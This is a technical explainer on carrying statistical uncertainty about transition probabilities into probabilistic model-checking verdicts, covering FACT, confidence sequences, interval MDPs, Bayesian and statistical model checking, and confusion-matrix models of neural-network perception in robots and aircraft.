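Suppose a component's failure probability must be below 0.001. If its true failure probability is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is 0.05 or less. The resulting upper limit is close to 3/n, so it takes 2,995 failure-free trials to bring it down to 0.001. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials, and with two failures it is about 6,300. A two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% error at each end, needs about 3,700 trials even with no failures.

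The component must also fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails with probability 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure probability can be at most about 0.000035.

Bounding each component separately takes many more observations than testing the whole system. Suppose a system uses five components one after another, and an engineer wants to show with 95% confidence that its overall failure probability is below 0.001. If they test whole runs, 2,995 without a failure are enough. If they bound each component separately, as FACT does, the five upper limits have to add up to 0.001, and each needs a confidence level of about 99% for the combined level to be 95%. This takes about 22,900 failure-free trials of every component.

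A rarely used component doesn't reduce the number of observations needed. In the sample file, only 407 of 10,000 requests reach the database, and none fail there. With so few observations, the upper limit on the database's failure probability is about 0.013, although the true value in the simulator is 0.0004. Multiplied by the share of requests that reach the database, this limit adds about 0.0005 to the bound on the system's failure probability. If all 10,000 requests had reached the database without a failure, the limit would have been 0.0005 and would have applied to every request, so it would have added the same amount. Each part that could fail adds about this much, however rarely the system uses it.

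These counts are still enough to show that the system meets the requirement of 99.5% successful requests. Clopper–Pearson intervals, with the error level divided among the five sets and then among each set's outcomes, give a lower bound of 0.9954 at 95% confidence. The article reached this conclusion only with its data set of 25,000.

### Stopping when the interval clears the limit

An engineer who keeps collecting data and checking until the interval clears the limit loses the stated confidence. The estimate fluctuates around the true value as data accumulate, and each check is another chance for the estimate to be so far off that the interval misses the true value. With ten checks at equally spaced sample sizes, at least one of the 95% intervals misses the true value in about 19% of repetitions. With a hundred checks, this rises to about 37%, and with unlimited checks a miss is certain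 to occur eventually.

Dividing α among a fixed number of planned checks solves the problem, but the engineer may not know how many checks they will need. A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that with probability at least 1 − α they all contain the true value. The engineer can therefore check after every observation and stop for any reason, without planning the number of checks in advance.

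Herbert Robbins gave a simple construction for a single probability. After n trials with k failures, the interval contains every p for which

(n + 1) · C(n, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > α

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. To see why it works, consider one divided by the left-hand side. This is the probability of the observed sequence averaged over all failure rates from 0 to 1, divided by its probability under p. If p is the true rate, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game, since its expected value after the next trial always equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, such a gambler's money ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The true p therefore drops out of the interval at some point with probability at most α.

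For the service call's 125 timeouts in 3,872 calls, the 95% confidence sequence gives a timeout probability between 0.0222 and 0.0449, a range about twice as wide as the Wilson interval. The failure probability is then between 0.0200 and 0.0406, so we can no longer conclude that it is below the limit of 0.04, as we could with the Wilson interval.

The engineer can narrow the sequence by replacing the plain average over failure rates with a weighted one, as long as they fix the weights before seeing the data. The weighting matters most for rare failures. Showing that a failure probability is below 0.001 takes about 12,400 failure-free trials with equal weights, but only about 3,700 if half the weight goes to a failure rate of exactly zero.

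Confidence sequences fit into FACT's procedure without changing its other steps. Each unknown probability gets its own sequence, and the error levels add up to α. With probability at least 1 − α, the interval for the property is then correct at every check. The sequences also handle loops, where a state's sample size depends on its own outcomes, because they are valid at whatever size the sample reaches.

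### Choosing which component to test next

Engineers who can test components separately can concentrate on the tests that narrow the final interval most. Suppose that component i contributes aᵢ/√nᵢ to the interval's width after nᵢ tests, each of which costs cᵢ. For a fixed budget, the interval is narrowest when nᵢ is proportional to (aᵢ/cᵢ) to the power 2/3. If two components cost the same per test and one has eight times the aᵢ of the other, it should therefore get four times as many tests.

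The difficulty is that aᵢ depends on the unknown probabilities. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) introduced VERACITY, which handles this by alternating between verification and testing. After each undecided result, it uses the current data to estimate how sensitive the property is to each component, then uses these estimates and the cost of testing to select the components to test in the next round.

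VERACITY recomputes a 95% interval in each round and stops once the interval no longer contains the limit. It does not correct for these repeated checks, so its final verdicts may be wrong more than 5% of the time. Using confidence sequences instead would fix this, but their wider intervals would require more tests.

The database in the web application handled all 407 observed calls without a failure, but so few calls cannot rule out a small failure rate, so it still contributes about a sixth of the bound on the system's failure probability. Testing the database directly with another 10,000 calls, if none failed, would remove nearly all of that contribution and raise the lower end of the interval for the probability of a successful request from 0.9954 to 0.9962. The test calls must resemble the queries that the application sends, because they count only if the database fails at the same rate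 under test as in use.

### Computing time

For the web application, PRISM derived each expression in less than 0.2 seconds. Computing an interval with hill climbing then took two to four minutes on a laptop, and the search accounted for more than 98% of that time. In the repetition with 100 random sets of probabilities, the average time for each property ranged from 2.8 to 4.5 minutes at 95% confidence and from 5.4 to 9.5 minutes at 99%.

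Hill climbing narrowed the intervals in those experiments by averages of 2.66% to 14.4%, depending on the property and the confidence level. Collecting 5% to 36% more data would have had the same effect. If each observation requires a test drive, a few minutes of computation takes less effort than collecting that data, but the search may also reduce coverage, as described earlier.

Computing an interval without the search takes seconds. In the tool paper, Calinescu and colleagues report about three to five seconds for nearly all properties. The one exception took 31.6 seconds, for a protocol that retransmits lost messages. The time evidently depends on the form of the expression as well as on the number of unknown probabilities. In their earlier article, they had suggested that the number of unknowns was the main factor, but this protocol has only four, while the web application has thirteen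 and took less than four seconds.

For larger models, deriving the expression can become the bottleneck. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) describes a currency trading system with six operations, each of which can call two alternative services and retry them. The Markov chain has only 29 states and 58 transitions, yet neither PRISM nor Storm derived the expression for the probability of success within an hour.

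The fPMC method splits the chain into fragments. A fragment is a group of states that the system can enter through only one state. Every transition from the fragment's exit states either leaves the group or returns to the entry. The tool derives the probability of reaching each exit from the entry, replaces the fragment with a single state, and analyses the smaller chain. It keeps the fragments' formulas separate instead of multiplying them out into one large ratio of polynomials. For the trading system, the analysis took 4.4 seconds and produced formulas with 1,456 arithmetic operations in total, which MATLAB evaluated in 0.002 seconds.

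Fang and colleagues tried 21 variants of the trading system with a limit of one hour each. Their tool solved all 21, Storm solved eight and PRISM four. Their tool's formulas were also often much shorter. For a variant with two services per operation and no retries, its formulas needed 479 operations, compared with 35,488 for Storm's. The new tool was usually slower on simple models, taking 2.6 seconds for the smallest variant, which Storm solved in 0.017 seconds. The method also fails to split a group of states in which every state has transitions to every other. *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (2022) extends the approach to rewards, and so to properties such as cost and response time.

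Even when a formula is derived quickly, finding its minimum and maximum still takes computation. Fang and colleagues name confidence intervals as one use of their formulas, but their experiments measure derivation time and the number of operations in each formula. A global solver has to divide the unknowns' ranges into many boxes and bound the formula in each, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. The trading system needs no solver if the services' success probabilities are the only unknowns, because a more reliable service can only make the whole system more reliable.

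## What other methods carry uncertainty about transition probabilities into the verdict?

FACT optimises a single formula over all the unknown probabilities, which can be slow when there are many, and it cannot analyse a model with choices. Interval Markov models scale better and allow choices, but they can give a much wider range for the answer. Bayesian verification describes the unknown probabilities with a distribution instead of limits. Statistical model checking needs no transition probabilities, because it counts how often whole runs of the system meet the requirement.

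### Interval Markov chains

An interval Markov chain gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The limits can come from the same counts and the same formula as in FACT. PRISM accepts intervals in place of probabilities, so the service call needs only one changed line:

```
[] s=0 -> [0.9617,0.9728]:(s'=1) + [0.0272,0.0383]:(s'=2);
```

The analysis allows any transition probabilities that lie within the limits and add up to one. The query Pmax=? [ F s=3 ] returns the highest failure probability these choices can produce, and Pmin=? returns the lowest.

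PRISM answers both queries by robust value iteration. For the highest failure probability, each state s has a value f(s), which starts at 1 for the fail state and at 0 for the others. Each round recalculates the value of every state that is not absorbing:

f(s) ← max over p of Σₜ p(t) · f(t)

Here p ranges over the allowed distributions and t over the successors of s. The maximum is easy to find. Every successor first gets its lower limit of probability. The rest goes to the successor with the highest value until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next highest, and so on.

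After one round, the timeout state has the value 0.9, because the client gives up with that probability. In the second round, the successors of invoke are success, with value 0, and timeout, with value 0.9. The lower limits on their probabilities, 0.9617 and 0.0272, leave 0.0111 unassigned. Adding all of it to timeout raises that probability to 0.0383, so the new value of invoke is 0.0383 × 0.9 = 0.0345. In the third round, a possible retry raises the value of timeout to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0345 = 0.9034. In the fourth, the value of invoke rises to 0.0346, and further rounds leave the first four decimals unchanged.

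Taking minima instead gives 0.0245, so the range is the same as FACT's. It is also a 95% confidence interval, for the same reason.

Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping too early gives a failure probability that is too low. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that a common stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results. Running a second iteration that approaches the answer from above shows how far off the first could still be.

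### An adversary who can change the probabilities

FACT looks for one value of x₂ that applies at every visit to the invoke state, while robust value iteration lets the adversary choose again at each visit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls these static and dynamic uncertainty, and reports that they give the same probability of reaching a state in an interval Markov chain. In the service call, a client that returns to invoke is in the same situation as at the start, so the adversary's worst choice is the same.

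The answers can differ if the requirement depends on how many steps have passed. For example, the probability that a call succeeds at exactly the second attempt is 0.1 · x₂ · (1 − x₂). Suppose the data show only that x₂ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If x₂ is fixed, the maximum probability is 0.025, at x₂ = 0.5. An adversary who can change x₂ between attempts picks 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, which gives 0.064.

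The difference can be larger when several states share an unknown. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* calls uncertainty "rectangular" when the adversary resolves it independently in each state. A rectangular model cannot represent two states using the same coin. In the algorithm that simulates a die, three states flip the first coin. If that coin's probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.9 and the second coin is fair, the probability of throwing a "two" is between 0.082 and 0.172. An interval Markov chain lets the adversary choose a different bias in each of the three states, so the range widens to between 0.018 and 0.573. This range is still correct, but too wide to be very useful.

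Letting an adversary change the probabilities protects against a system that changes over time only if the interval covers every value the probability takes. If the service times out with probability 0.01 at night and 0.10 by day, the pooled counts might give an interval of 0.0272 to 0.0383, which contains neither value.

### Adding choices

An interval MDP combines intervals with decisions. If the controller wants to avoid failure, the update rule first takes the adversary's maximum for each available action a and then the smallest of these:

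f(s) ← min over a of max over p of Σₜ p(t) · f(t)

Suppose the client can also use a rival service, which timed out on 3 of 100 calls. Its estimated timeout probability of 0.03 is slightly lower than the first service's 0.0323, so the rival is the better choice on point estimates alone. But 100 calls is a small sample, so the rival's 95% interval is wide, from 0.0103 to 0.0845. In the worst case, the failure probability is 0.0767 with the rival and 0.0346 with the first service, so the first service is the robust choice. The PRISM query for this is Pminmax=?, where "min" refers to the client's strategy and "max" to the uncertain probabilities.

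The client picks a service after seeing the data, so the 95% guarantee must hold for both intervals together, including the one for the service the client doesn't pick. Giving each interval an error level of 2.5% achieves this and raises the bound for the first service from 0.0346 to 0.0355.

### Requirements on endless runs, and intervals learned from samples

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to requirements in linear temporal logic, which can describe runs that never end, such as those of a drone that must return to its target again and again. The usual method translates the requirement into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks a run's progress, and analyses the automaton and the model together.

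Bahmani and colleagues find that the difficulty of the analysis depends on whether any interval includes zero. They call an interval MDP stable if every transition is impossible or has a lower limit above zero. In a stable model, the adversary can make a possible transition rare but cannot remove it, so the automata that work for ordinary MDPs still work. The problem then reduces to computing the probability of reaching certain states. In an unstable model, the adversary can remove transitions, and the analysis becomes a game between controller and adversary that needs a more restrictive kind of automaton.

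If a client retries after every timeout and the lower limit on each attempt's probability of success is zero, the adversary can block success forever. Any lower limit above zero guarantees that the client eventually succeeds.

The article's two test problems, a drone and a spacecraft, produced models with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. At this size, it is essential to handle the adversary by sorting successors, because the number of extreme distributions can grow exponentially with the number of successors. A state with 21 successors can have nearly four million of them, according to a formula in the article. One of the two algorithms alternates between finding the best strategy for fixed probabilities and the worst probabilities for the resulting values. It converged in about five rounds on a model with 1,600 states.

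Bahmani and colleagues give two results for intervals learned from samples. If the system is linear with known dynamics and only the noise is unknown, enough samples will make the model stable. If the dynamics are nonlinear and unknown except for a limit on how sharply they respond to changes in state, some intervals may include zero. Neither result includes a confidence level for the final verdict. For the technical details, they refer to earlier work on building such models.

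FACT's argument can supply the confidence level, because the verdict is correct whenever every interval contains the true probability. For 14.9 million transitions and an overall error level of 5%, the Bonferroni inequality allows each interval an error level of about 3 in a billion. In the normal approximation, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 5.9, so each interval becomes three times as wide, a modest increase for so many transitions. The approximation is unreliable that far into the tail, however, and an exact method would be safer.

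Bahmani and colleagues also argue that models from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable, since every observed transition has a positive probability in the learned model. This is true only if the learned model gives every unobserved transition a probability of zero. An engineer who allows for unobserved transitions has to give them intervals that start at zero, which makes the model unstable. To use the faster algorithms, the engineer therefore needs some other reason to rule out these transitions, such as known physics.

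### Bayesian verification

Bayesian verification starts from a prior distribution for each unknown probability. Bayes' rule combines it with the counts to give a posterior distribution. For a state with two outcomes, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to

xᵃ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

The update only requires addition. After k timeouts in n calls, a prior with parameters a and b becomes a posterior with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior therefore acts like a + b imaginary calls, a of which timed out. For three or more outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution works the same way, with one parameter per outcome.

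With a = b = 1, all values of x₂ are equally plausible before any data are seen. After 125 timeouts and 3,747 successes, x₂ has a Beta distribution with parameters 126 and 3,748. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.0272 to 0.0383, and the corresponding failure probabilities run from 0.0245 to 0.0346. The latter range is a 95% credible interval for the failure probability, and it equals FACT's confidence interval to four decimals.

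Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior also gives a probability that the failure probability is below 0.03. The failure probability is below that threshold when x₂ is below 0.0332, which has a posterior probability of 61%. That figure depends on the prior, as two other priors show. Each has as much weight as 1,000 calls and might come from an earlier version of the service or from an expert.

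| Prior for the timeout probability | 95% credible interval for the failure probability | Probability that the requirement holds |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally plausible | 0.025 to 0.035 | 61% |
| Centred on 0.02, worth 1,000 calls | 0.023 to 0.031 | 92% |
| Centred on 0.05, worth 1,000 calls | 0.028 to 0.037 | 16% |

The data are the same in every row. Using a prior is an advantage if it reflects real experience, because that experience then counts towards the verdict, but the 92% means little if someone chose the prior for convenience.

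A credible interval also has a different guarantee from a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval must contain the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that value is. A 95% credible interval achieves 95% coverage on average across services whose timeout probabilities follow the prior, but its coverage can be much lower for a particular timeout probability. For example, if the true value is 0.04 and the prior is the one centred on 0.02, the interval contains the true value in only about 70% of repetitions.

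With thousands of observed timeouts, any reasonable prior would give nearly the same answer, but when failures are rare, even priors meant to be neutral give different answers. Suppose an engineer wants a 95% posterior probability that a component fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and no test has failed. If all failure probabilities are considered equally plausible beforehand, this takes 2,994 tests, almost the same as the 2,995 for a confidence bound. With Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative with a = b = 0.5, it takes only about 1,900.

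### From a posterior to a property

When a property depends on several unknowns, a computer can draw a value for each from its posterior, evaluate the property expression with those values, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is a 95% credible interval. This method needs no optimiser, so local extrema are not a problem. The formulas for the currency trading system take 0.002 seconds to evaluate, so 10,000 draws would take about 20 seconds.

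The resulting interval can also be narrower than FACT's. For the web application's x₂ · y₂, with all values equally plausible beforehand, the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.028 to 0.037. It is about a quarter narrower than the recalculated FACT interval with equal levels, because random draws seldom put both probabilities at their upper ends at once. It is nearly identical to the interval computed directly from the share of requests that the file cache answered.

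A tool can also use Bayesian inference without carrying any uncertainty into the result. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a framework that verifies several connected models of different types together. In one example, a robot arm helps a person to dress. A model of the arm gives the probability that it picks up the garment in time, and a model of two image classifiers gives the probability of recognising the person's state correctly. Both probabilities feed into a third model, which is used to choose between dressing quickly and slowly.

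ULTIMATE infers parameters from data with either a simple mean or a Bayesian estimator that combines a prior value with observations. Either way, each parameter enters the model as a single number, so the verified probability is also a single number, with no interval. The case studies recompute results for a range of parameter values, which shows how sensitive the results are to them, but the data do not determine that range.

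The missing uncertainty can be large. The article gives an example of the data ULTIMATE would use to estimate how fast the arm works, a list of durations that begins with 47, 92 and 61 seconds. If these three were all the data, the mean would be 67 seconds and, under the model's assumption of exponential durations, the arm would complete an attempt within 90 seconds with probability 0.74. The 95% confidence interval for that probability would run from 0.24 to 0.96.

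ULTIMATE could carry this uncertainty into the verdict by sampling parameters from their posteriors and verifying the connected models once per sample. The dressing example takes 3.1 seconds to verify, so 1,000 samples would take under an hour. The strategy would have to stay the same across samples, because choosing a new one for each sample would assume that the true parameters are known in advance.

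### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking generates many independent runs, checks the requirement on each, and uses the share of successes as the estimate. The simplest guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − α, the estimate is within ε of the true probability if the number of runs is at least

N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs, regardless of the size of the model or the true probability. Budde and colleagues calculate that, for the same precision, a Wilson interval with a continuity correction needs at most 9,700 runs and a Clopper–Pearson interval needs 9,701. They advise against using Hoeffding's bound to estimate probabilities.

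The waste is greater when the probability is close to zero. If the service's true failure probability is 0.0291, showing that it is below 0.03 takes about 2.5 million runs with Hoeffding's bound, but about 150,000 with an interval that accounts for the low failure rate.

Most tools, including PRISM, generate runs by simulating a model whose probabilities the user has entered. Simulating the service call ten million times with x₂ = 0.0323 gives a very narrow interval around 0.029, but that interval measures only the simulation error. It leaves out the uncertainty from having observed only 3,872 attempts. To include that uncertainty, the runs have to come from the real system or from a simulator that contains the actual component.

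For the service, a run is a complete call, including any retries. Suppose that 12 of the 125 timeouts led to a retry and 113 to the client giving up. The 3,872 attempts then made up 3,860 calls, of which 113 failed. The 95% Wilson interval for the failure probability runs from 0.0244 to 0.0351. This interval is slightly wider than FACT's because it does not use the known retry probability of 0.1. Hoeffding's bound on the same calls gives 0.007 to 0.051.

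The direct count includes the additional failures from an overloaded server, which FACT's model leaves out because it assumes that retries time out as often as first attempts. The direct count still requires the calls to be independent and representative of future use.

### Which statistical methods are sound

Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage reaches the stated level for every true probability. By this standard, the ordinary Wilson interval that FACT uses is unsound, because its coverage is right on average but falls short for some probabilities. They also reviewed the default methods of eleven tools and found many unsound, including the Student's t interval in PRISM. PRISM users can select Hoeffding's bound instead.

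For rewards, coverage can fall far below the nominal level. In one example, one run in 1,000 earns a very large reward, and the tool has 500 runs. A nominal 95% interval contained the true mean in only about 39% of repetitions, because 500 runs miss the rare event about 61% of the time. When they do, all the observed rewards are equal, and the interval shrinks to a single wrong value.

A sound method needs an upper limit on the reward of a single run, which may not exist. For example, the number of attempts per call has no upper limit, since a client may keep retrying. Budde and colleagues prove that a sound interval is possible in theory, given limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward. But even for a chain with five states, the proof requires runs longer than 100 million times the number of states. In practice, they offer only a lower limit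 when a run's reward has no upper limit.

A model of the parts has a clear advantage here because the expected number of attempts can be calculated from it as 1 / (1 − 0.1x₂). The interval for x₂ then gives a 95% interval of 1.0027 to 1.0038 attempts, so the requirement of at most 1.1 is met with 95% confidence.

### Whole runs or separate parts

Testing whole runs is efficient when any one of several components can cause a failure, as in the earlier example with five components in sequence. It is the less efficient method when a failure requires several things to go wrong together.

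Suppose a client uses two services and fails only if both fail, and the probability of this must be at most 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing the whole system takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If the engineer tests each service separately, 1,165 failure-free calls to each are enough, because they bound each failure probability by about 0.0032, and the product of the bounds is about 0.00001. This calculation is valid only if the services fail independently. If a shared network connection can take both down at once, the bound is wrong, and only tests of the whole system would reveal the error.

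Simulation also has difficulty with choices, because it can sample a run only if every choice is resolved. PRISM resolves them uniformly at random and displays a warning. If the client in the service call decides whether to retry, PRISM simulates a client that retries half the time, which gives a failure probability of about 0.016. This is neither the best case nor the worst, since the probability ranges from 0 to 0.032 across all strategies.

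Data from whole runs are also harder to reuse. If the developers raise the retry probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the old record of failed calls doesn't apply to the new client. FACT can put the old counts for x₂ into the new formula, 0.5x₂ / (1 − 0.5x₂), and obtain an interval from 0.0138 to 0.0195. The developers can therefore conclude that the redesigned client meets the limit of 0.03 before they run it, provided retries behave like first attempts. A modest number of complete calls with the new client would test that assumption.

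### The methods compared

The last column gives each method's 95% range for the failure probability of the original service call. The Bayesian range uses the prior in which all values are equally plausible, and the range for statistical model checking uses the assumed 12 retries.

| Method | Inputs | Main assumptions | Type of guarantee | Scaling | Service call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | Markov chain and counts for each uncertain state | Correct structure, fixed probabilities, independent observations | Confidence interval | Seconds to minutes for up to 13 unknowns; deriving and optimising the formula can become slow | 0.0245 to 0.0346 |
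| Interval Markov chain or MDP | Model with limits on each transition probability | Correct structure; true probabilities within the limits at every step | Worst and best case; a confidence interval if the limits hold simultaneously with known confidence | Millions of transitions; ranges widen when states share an unknown | 0.0245 to 0.0346 |
| Bayesian verification | Model, counts and a prior | Correct structure, independent observations, a defensible prior | Probability statement that depends on the prior | One evaluation of the formula or model per draw | 0.0245 to 0.0346 |
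| Statistical model checking | Complete runs of the system or a faithful simulator | Independent, representative runs; every choice settled | Confidence interval, if the statistical method is sound | Number of runs does not depend on model size, but grows as 1/ε² and is high for rare failures | 0.0244 to 0.0351 |

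## How can a neural network be represented in a Markov model?

The usual way is to replace the network with its measured error rates. Developers run the network on labelled test data, measure how often it gives each answer in each true situation, and use these frequencies as transition probabilities. The resulting small probabilistic model, called a perception abstraction, represents both the network and its sensor.

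### Why a model checker cannot analyse the network directly

TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. Each image has 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 216,000 numbers. To include the network in a Markov chain, an engineer would need to know the probability of every possible image at every position of the aircraft.

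Nobody can write a formula for the image a camera will produce at a given position. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) points out that many different images correspond to the same position, depending on light, weather and temporary sensor faults. There is no formula for the correct answer either, because it would have to define, in terms of pixels, what a taxiway looks like from two metres left of the centre line. Developers have only example images labelled with the right answers.

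Some tools do analyse networks mathematically, but they prove more limited properties, for instance that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. That answer may still be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover what the aircraft does next. Other researchers have verified complete systems that include the actual network. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, such proofs work for sensors that produce a few numbers but become intractable for images.

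### From a confusion matrix to transition probabilities

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each answer. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's heading estimates into three classes: roughly straight (within about 12 degrees of the centre line's direction), turned to one side, and turned to the other. On 11,108 test images, the counts were:

| True heading | Answer: straight (0) | Answer: one side (1) | Answer: other side (2) | Total |
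|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (0) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| One side (1) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Other side (2) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. The first row, for example, becomes 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, 2,139/7,035 = 0.304 and 148/7,035 = 0.021. In PRISM's language, the three rows are three commands:

```
[look] heading=0 -> 4748/7035 : (answer'=0) + 2139/7035 : (answer'=1) + 148/7035 : (answer'=2);
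[look] heading=1 -> 91/2101 : (answer'=0) + 2010/2101 : (answer'=1) + 0/2101 : (answer'=2);
[look] heading=2 -> 744/1972 : (answer'=0) + 211/1972 : (answer'=1) + 1017/1972 : (answer'=2);
```

The variable `heading` is the true heading, and `answer` is the network's estimate of it. The controller reads only `answer`, but the aircraft's movement depends on `heading`, so the model can include the effects of a wrong answer. For a network with K possible answers, the model needs K² probabilities, one for each pair of true value and answer, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

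The probabilities describe which images the camera happens to take, since the network always produces the same output for the same image.

Dividing by rows gives probabilities that don't depend on the mix of classes in the test set, as long as the images within each class are typical. By contrast, only 46% of the 4,360 images that TaxiNet classified as "one side" belonged to that class, and this share depends on how many straight images the test set contains. The Markov chain itself determines how often the aircraft is at each heading.

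Using the shares directly as probabilities makes the mistake in the second row impossible in the model, because its share is zero. However, 2,101 images without an error are compatible with a probability of up to about 0.0014. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for such probabilities. The commands also assume that errors are independent each time the system uses the network, which is questionable when successive images are nearly identical.

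### Sorting predictions with run-time checks

Some of a network's predictions are more trustworthy than others, and a controller can use this if it can tell them apart. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie et al., 2024) introduced DeepDECS, which uses run-time checks to distinguish them. Each check examines the network and its current input while the system is operating and returns true or false. The combined results of n checks sort the predictions into 2ⁿ groups, each with its own confusion matrix.

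Calinescu and colleagues used two checks:

- **Confidence.** A classifier assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each class and answers with the highest. These scores are often poor estimates of the probability of being right, so the developers first calibrate them, that is, rescale them to match the observed accuracy better. An answer passes if its calibrated score is at least 0.8.
- **Local robustness.** An answer passes if no change to the input smaller than a set distance, here 0.05, would alter it. An extra layer in the network establishes this from a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

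A network can be both confident and robust when it is wrong, so passing both checks does not guarantee that an answer is right. The checks are useful only if answers that pass are right more often than answers that fail, which the confusion matrices measure.

The first case study is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints, for instance in a warehouse, and may collide with another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts from the other agent's relative position, speed, angle and rate of turn whether the robot is on a collision course. The robot then either proceeds or waits and looks again. The confidence check split 49,000 simulated test samples as follows:

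| Confidence check | True situation | Predicted collision | Predicted no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Collision course | 2,302 | 180 |
| Passed | No collision course | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| Failed | Collision course | 2,786 | 353 |
| Failed | No collision course | 8,447 | 8,571 |

About 59% of the samples passed the check. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right 95% of the time if the check passed and 50% of the time if it failed. When the robot was on a collision course, the difference was much smaller: 93% if the check passed and 89% if it failed.

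### Adding the errors to a model with perfect perception

The engineer first writes a Markov chain in which the controller always knows the true situation. The system, the environment and the controller take turns, so the robot moves, then the situation is observed, and then the controller decides. The waiting probabilities are unknowns, so each choice of values defines a different controller.

A program then adds two variables to the model, the network's answer and the results of the checks, and makes the controller's decision depend on them instead of on the truth. For a true class k, an answer k′ and a combination of check results v, it uses the probability

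p(k, k′, v) = (test inputs of class k with answer k′ and results v) / (all test inputs of class k)

In the robot's model, the chance of being on a collision course is 0.25 whenever another agent is nearby. With the confidence check, the observation step becomes:

```
[monitor] t=2 ->
    0.25*2302/5621   : (k'=1)&(kh'=1)&(v'=true)
  + 0.25*180/5621    : (k'=1)&(kh'=2)&(v'=true)
  + 0.25*2786/5621   : (k'=1)&(kh'=1)&(v'=false)
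  + 0.25*353/5621    : (k'=1)&(kh'=2)&(v'=false)
  + 0.75*1266/43379  : (k'=2)&(kh'=1)&(v'=true)
  + 0.75*25095/43379 : (k'=2)&(kh'=2)&(v'=true)
  + 0.75*8447/43379  : (k'=2)&(kh'=1)&(v'=false)
  + 0.75*8571/43379  : (k'=2)&(kh'=2)&(v'=false);
```

Here `k` is the true situation (1 for a collision course, 2 for none), `kh` is the network's answer and `v` is the result of the check. The article's worked example instead divides each count by the class total within that count's group, for instance 2,302 by 2,482. This gives the accuracy figures quoted above, but if those figures were used in the command, its probabilities would add up to two.

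The controller now has one waiting probability for each combination of answer and check result. Write x(k′, v) for these. When the true situation is k, the robot waits with probability

w(k) = sum over all k′ and v of p(k, k′, v) · x(k′, v)

Calinescu and colleagues prove that the system then satisfies the same requirements as one with perfect perception whose controller waits with probability w(k) in situation k. A controller that relies on the network therefore can't outperform the best controller with perfect perception. If no controller with perfect perception can meet the requirements, improving the network won't help. Even if one can, a controller that relies on the network may not, because the same answer and check result can occur in both situations, and the controller has to treat them alike.

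### What the check gains for the robot

The robot must avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9, and among the controllers that manage this, the designer wants good trade-offs between safety and speed. Another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, so the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.2 each time it looks. Solving the equations by hand, as for the service call, gives

probability of collision = 0.2(1 − w₁) / (1 − 0.2w₁ − 0.6w₂)

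where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of waiting when the robot is and isn't on a collision course. The trip to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, each wait adds 5 and each collision 2.57. The published counts then give these results:

| Controller | Probability of no collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Never waits | 0.800 | 10.5 |
| Perfect perception; waits only on a collision course | 1.000 | 11.2 |
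| Waits after every predicted collision | 0.972 | 12.3 |
| Also waits after "no collision" if the confidence check fails | 0.988 | 14.0 |
| As safe as the previous one, but without the check | 0.988 | 22.6 |

(The calculation counts a collision only if the robot proceeds while on a collision course, as the article describes. The printed PRISM listing also counts one when the robot meets nobody on its first look, because the variable `k` starts at 1.)

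The last two rows show the benefit of the check. Without it, the controller can't distinguish a reliable "no collision" answer from a doubtful one, so it has to wait after 83% of all "no collision" answers to be as safe as it is with the check.

DeepDECS searches for controllers. For the robot, it varied each waiting probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 14,641 controllers with one check. PRISM analysed each of them, and the search kept those that met the requirement and that no other controller beat on both safety and time. This took less than an hour on a laptop.

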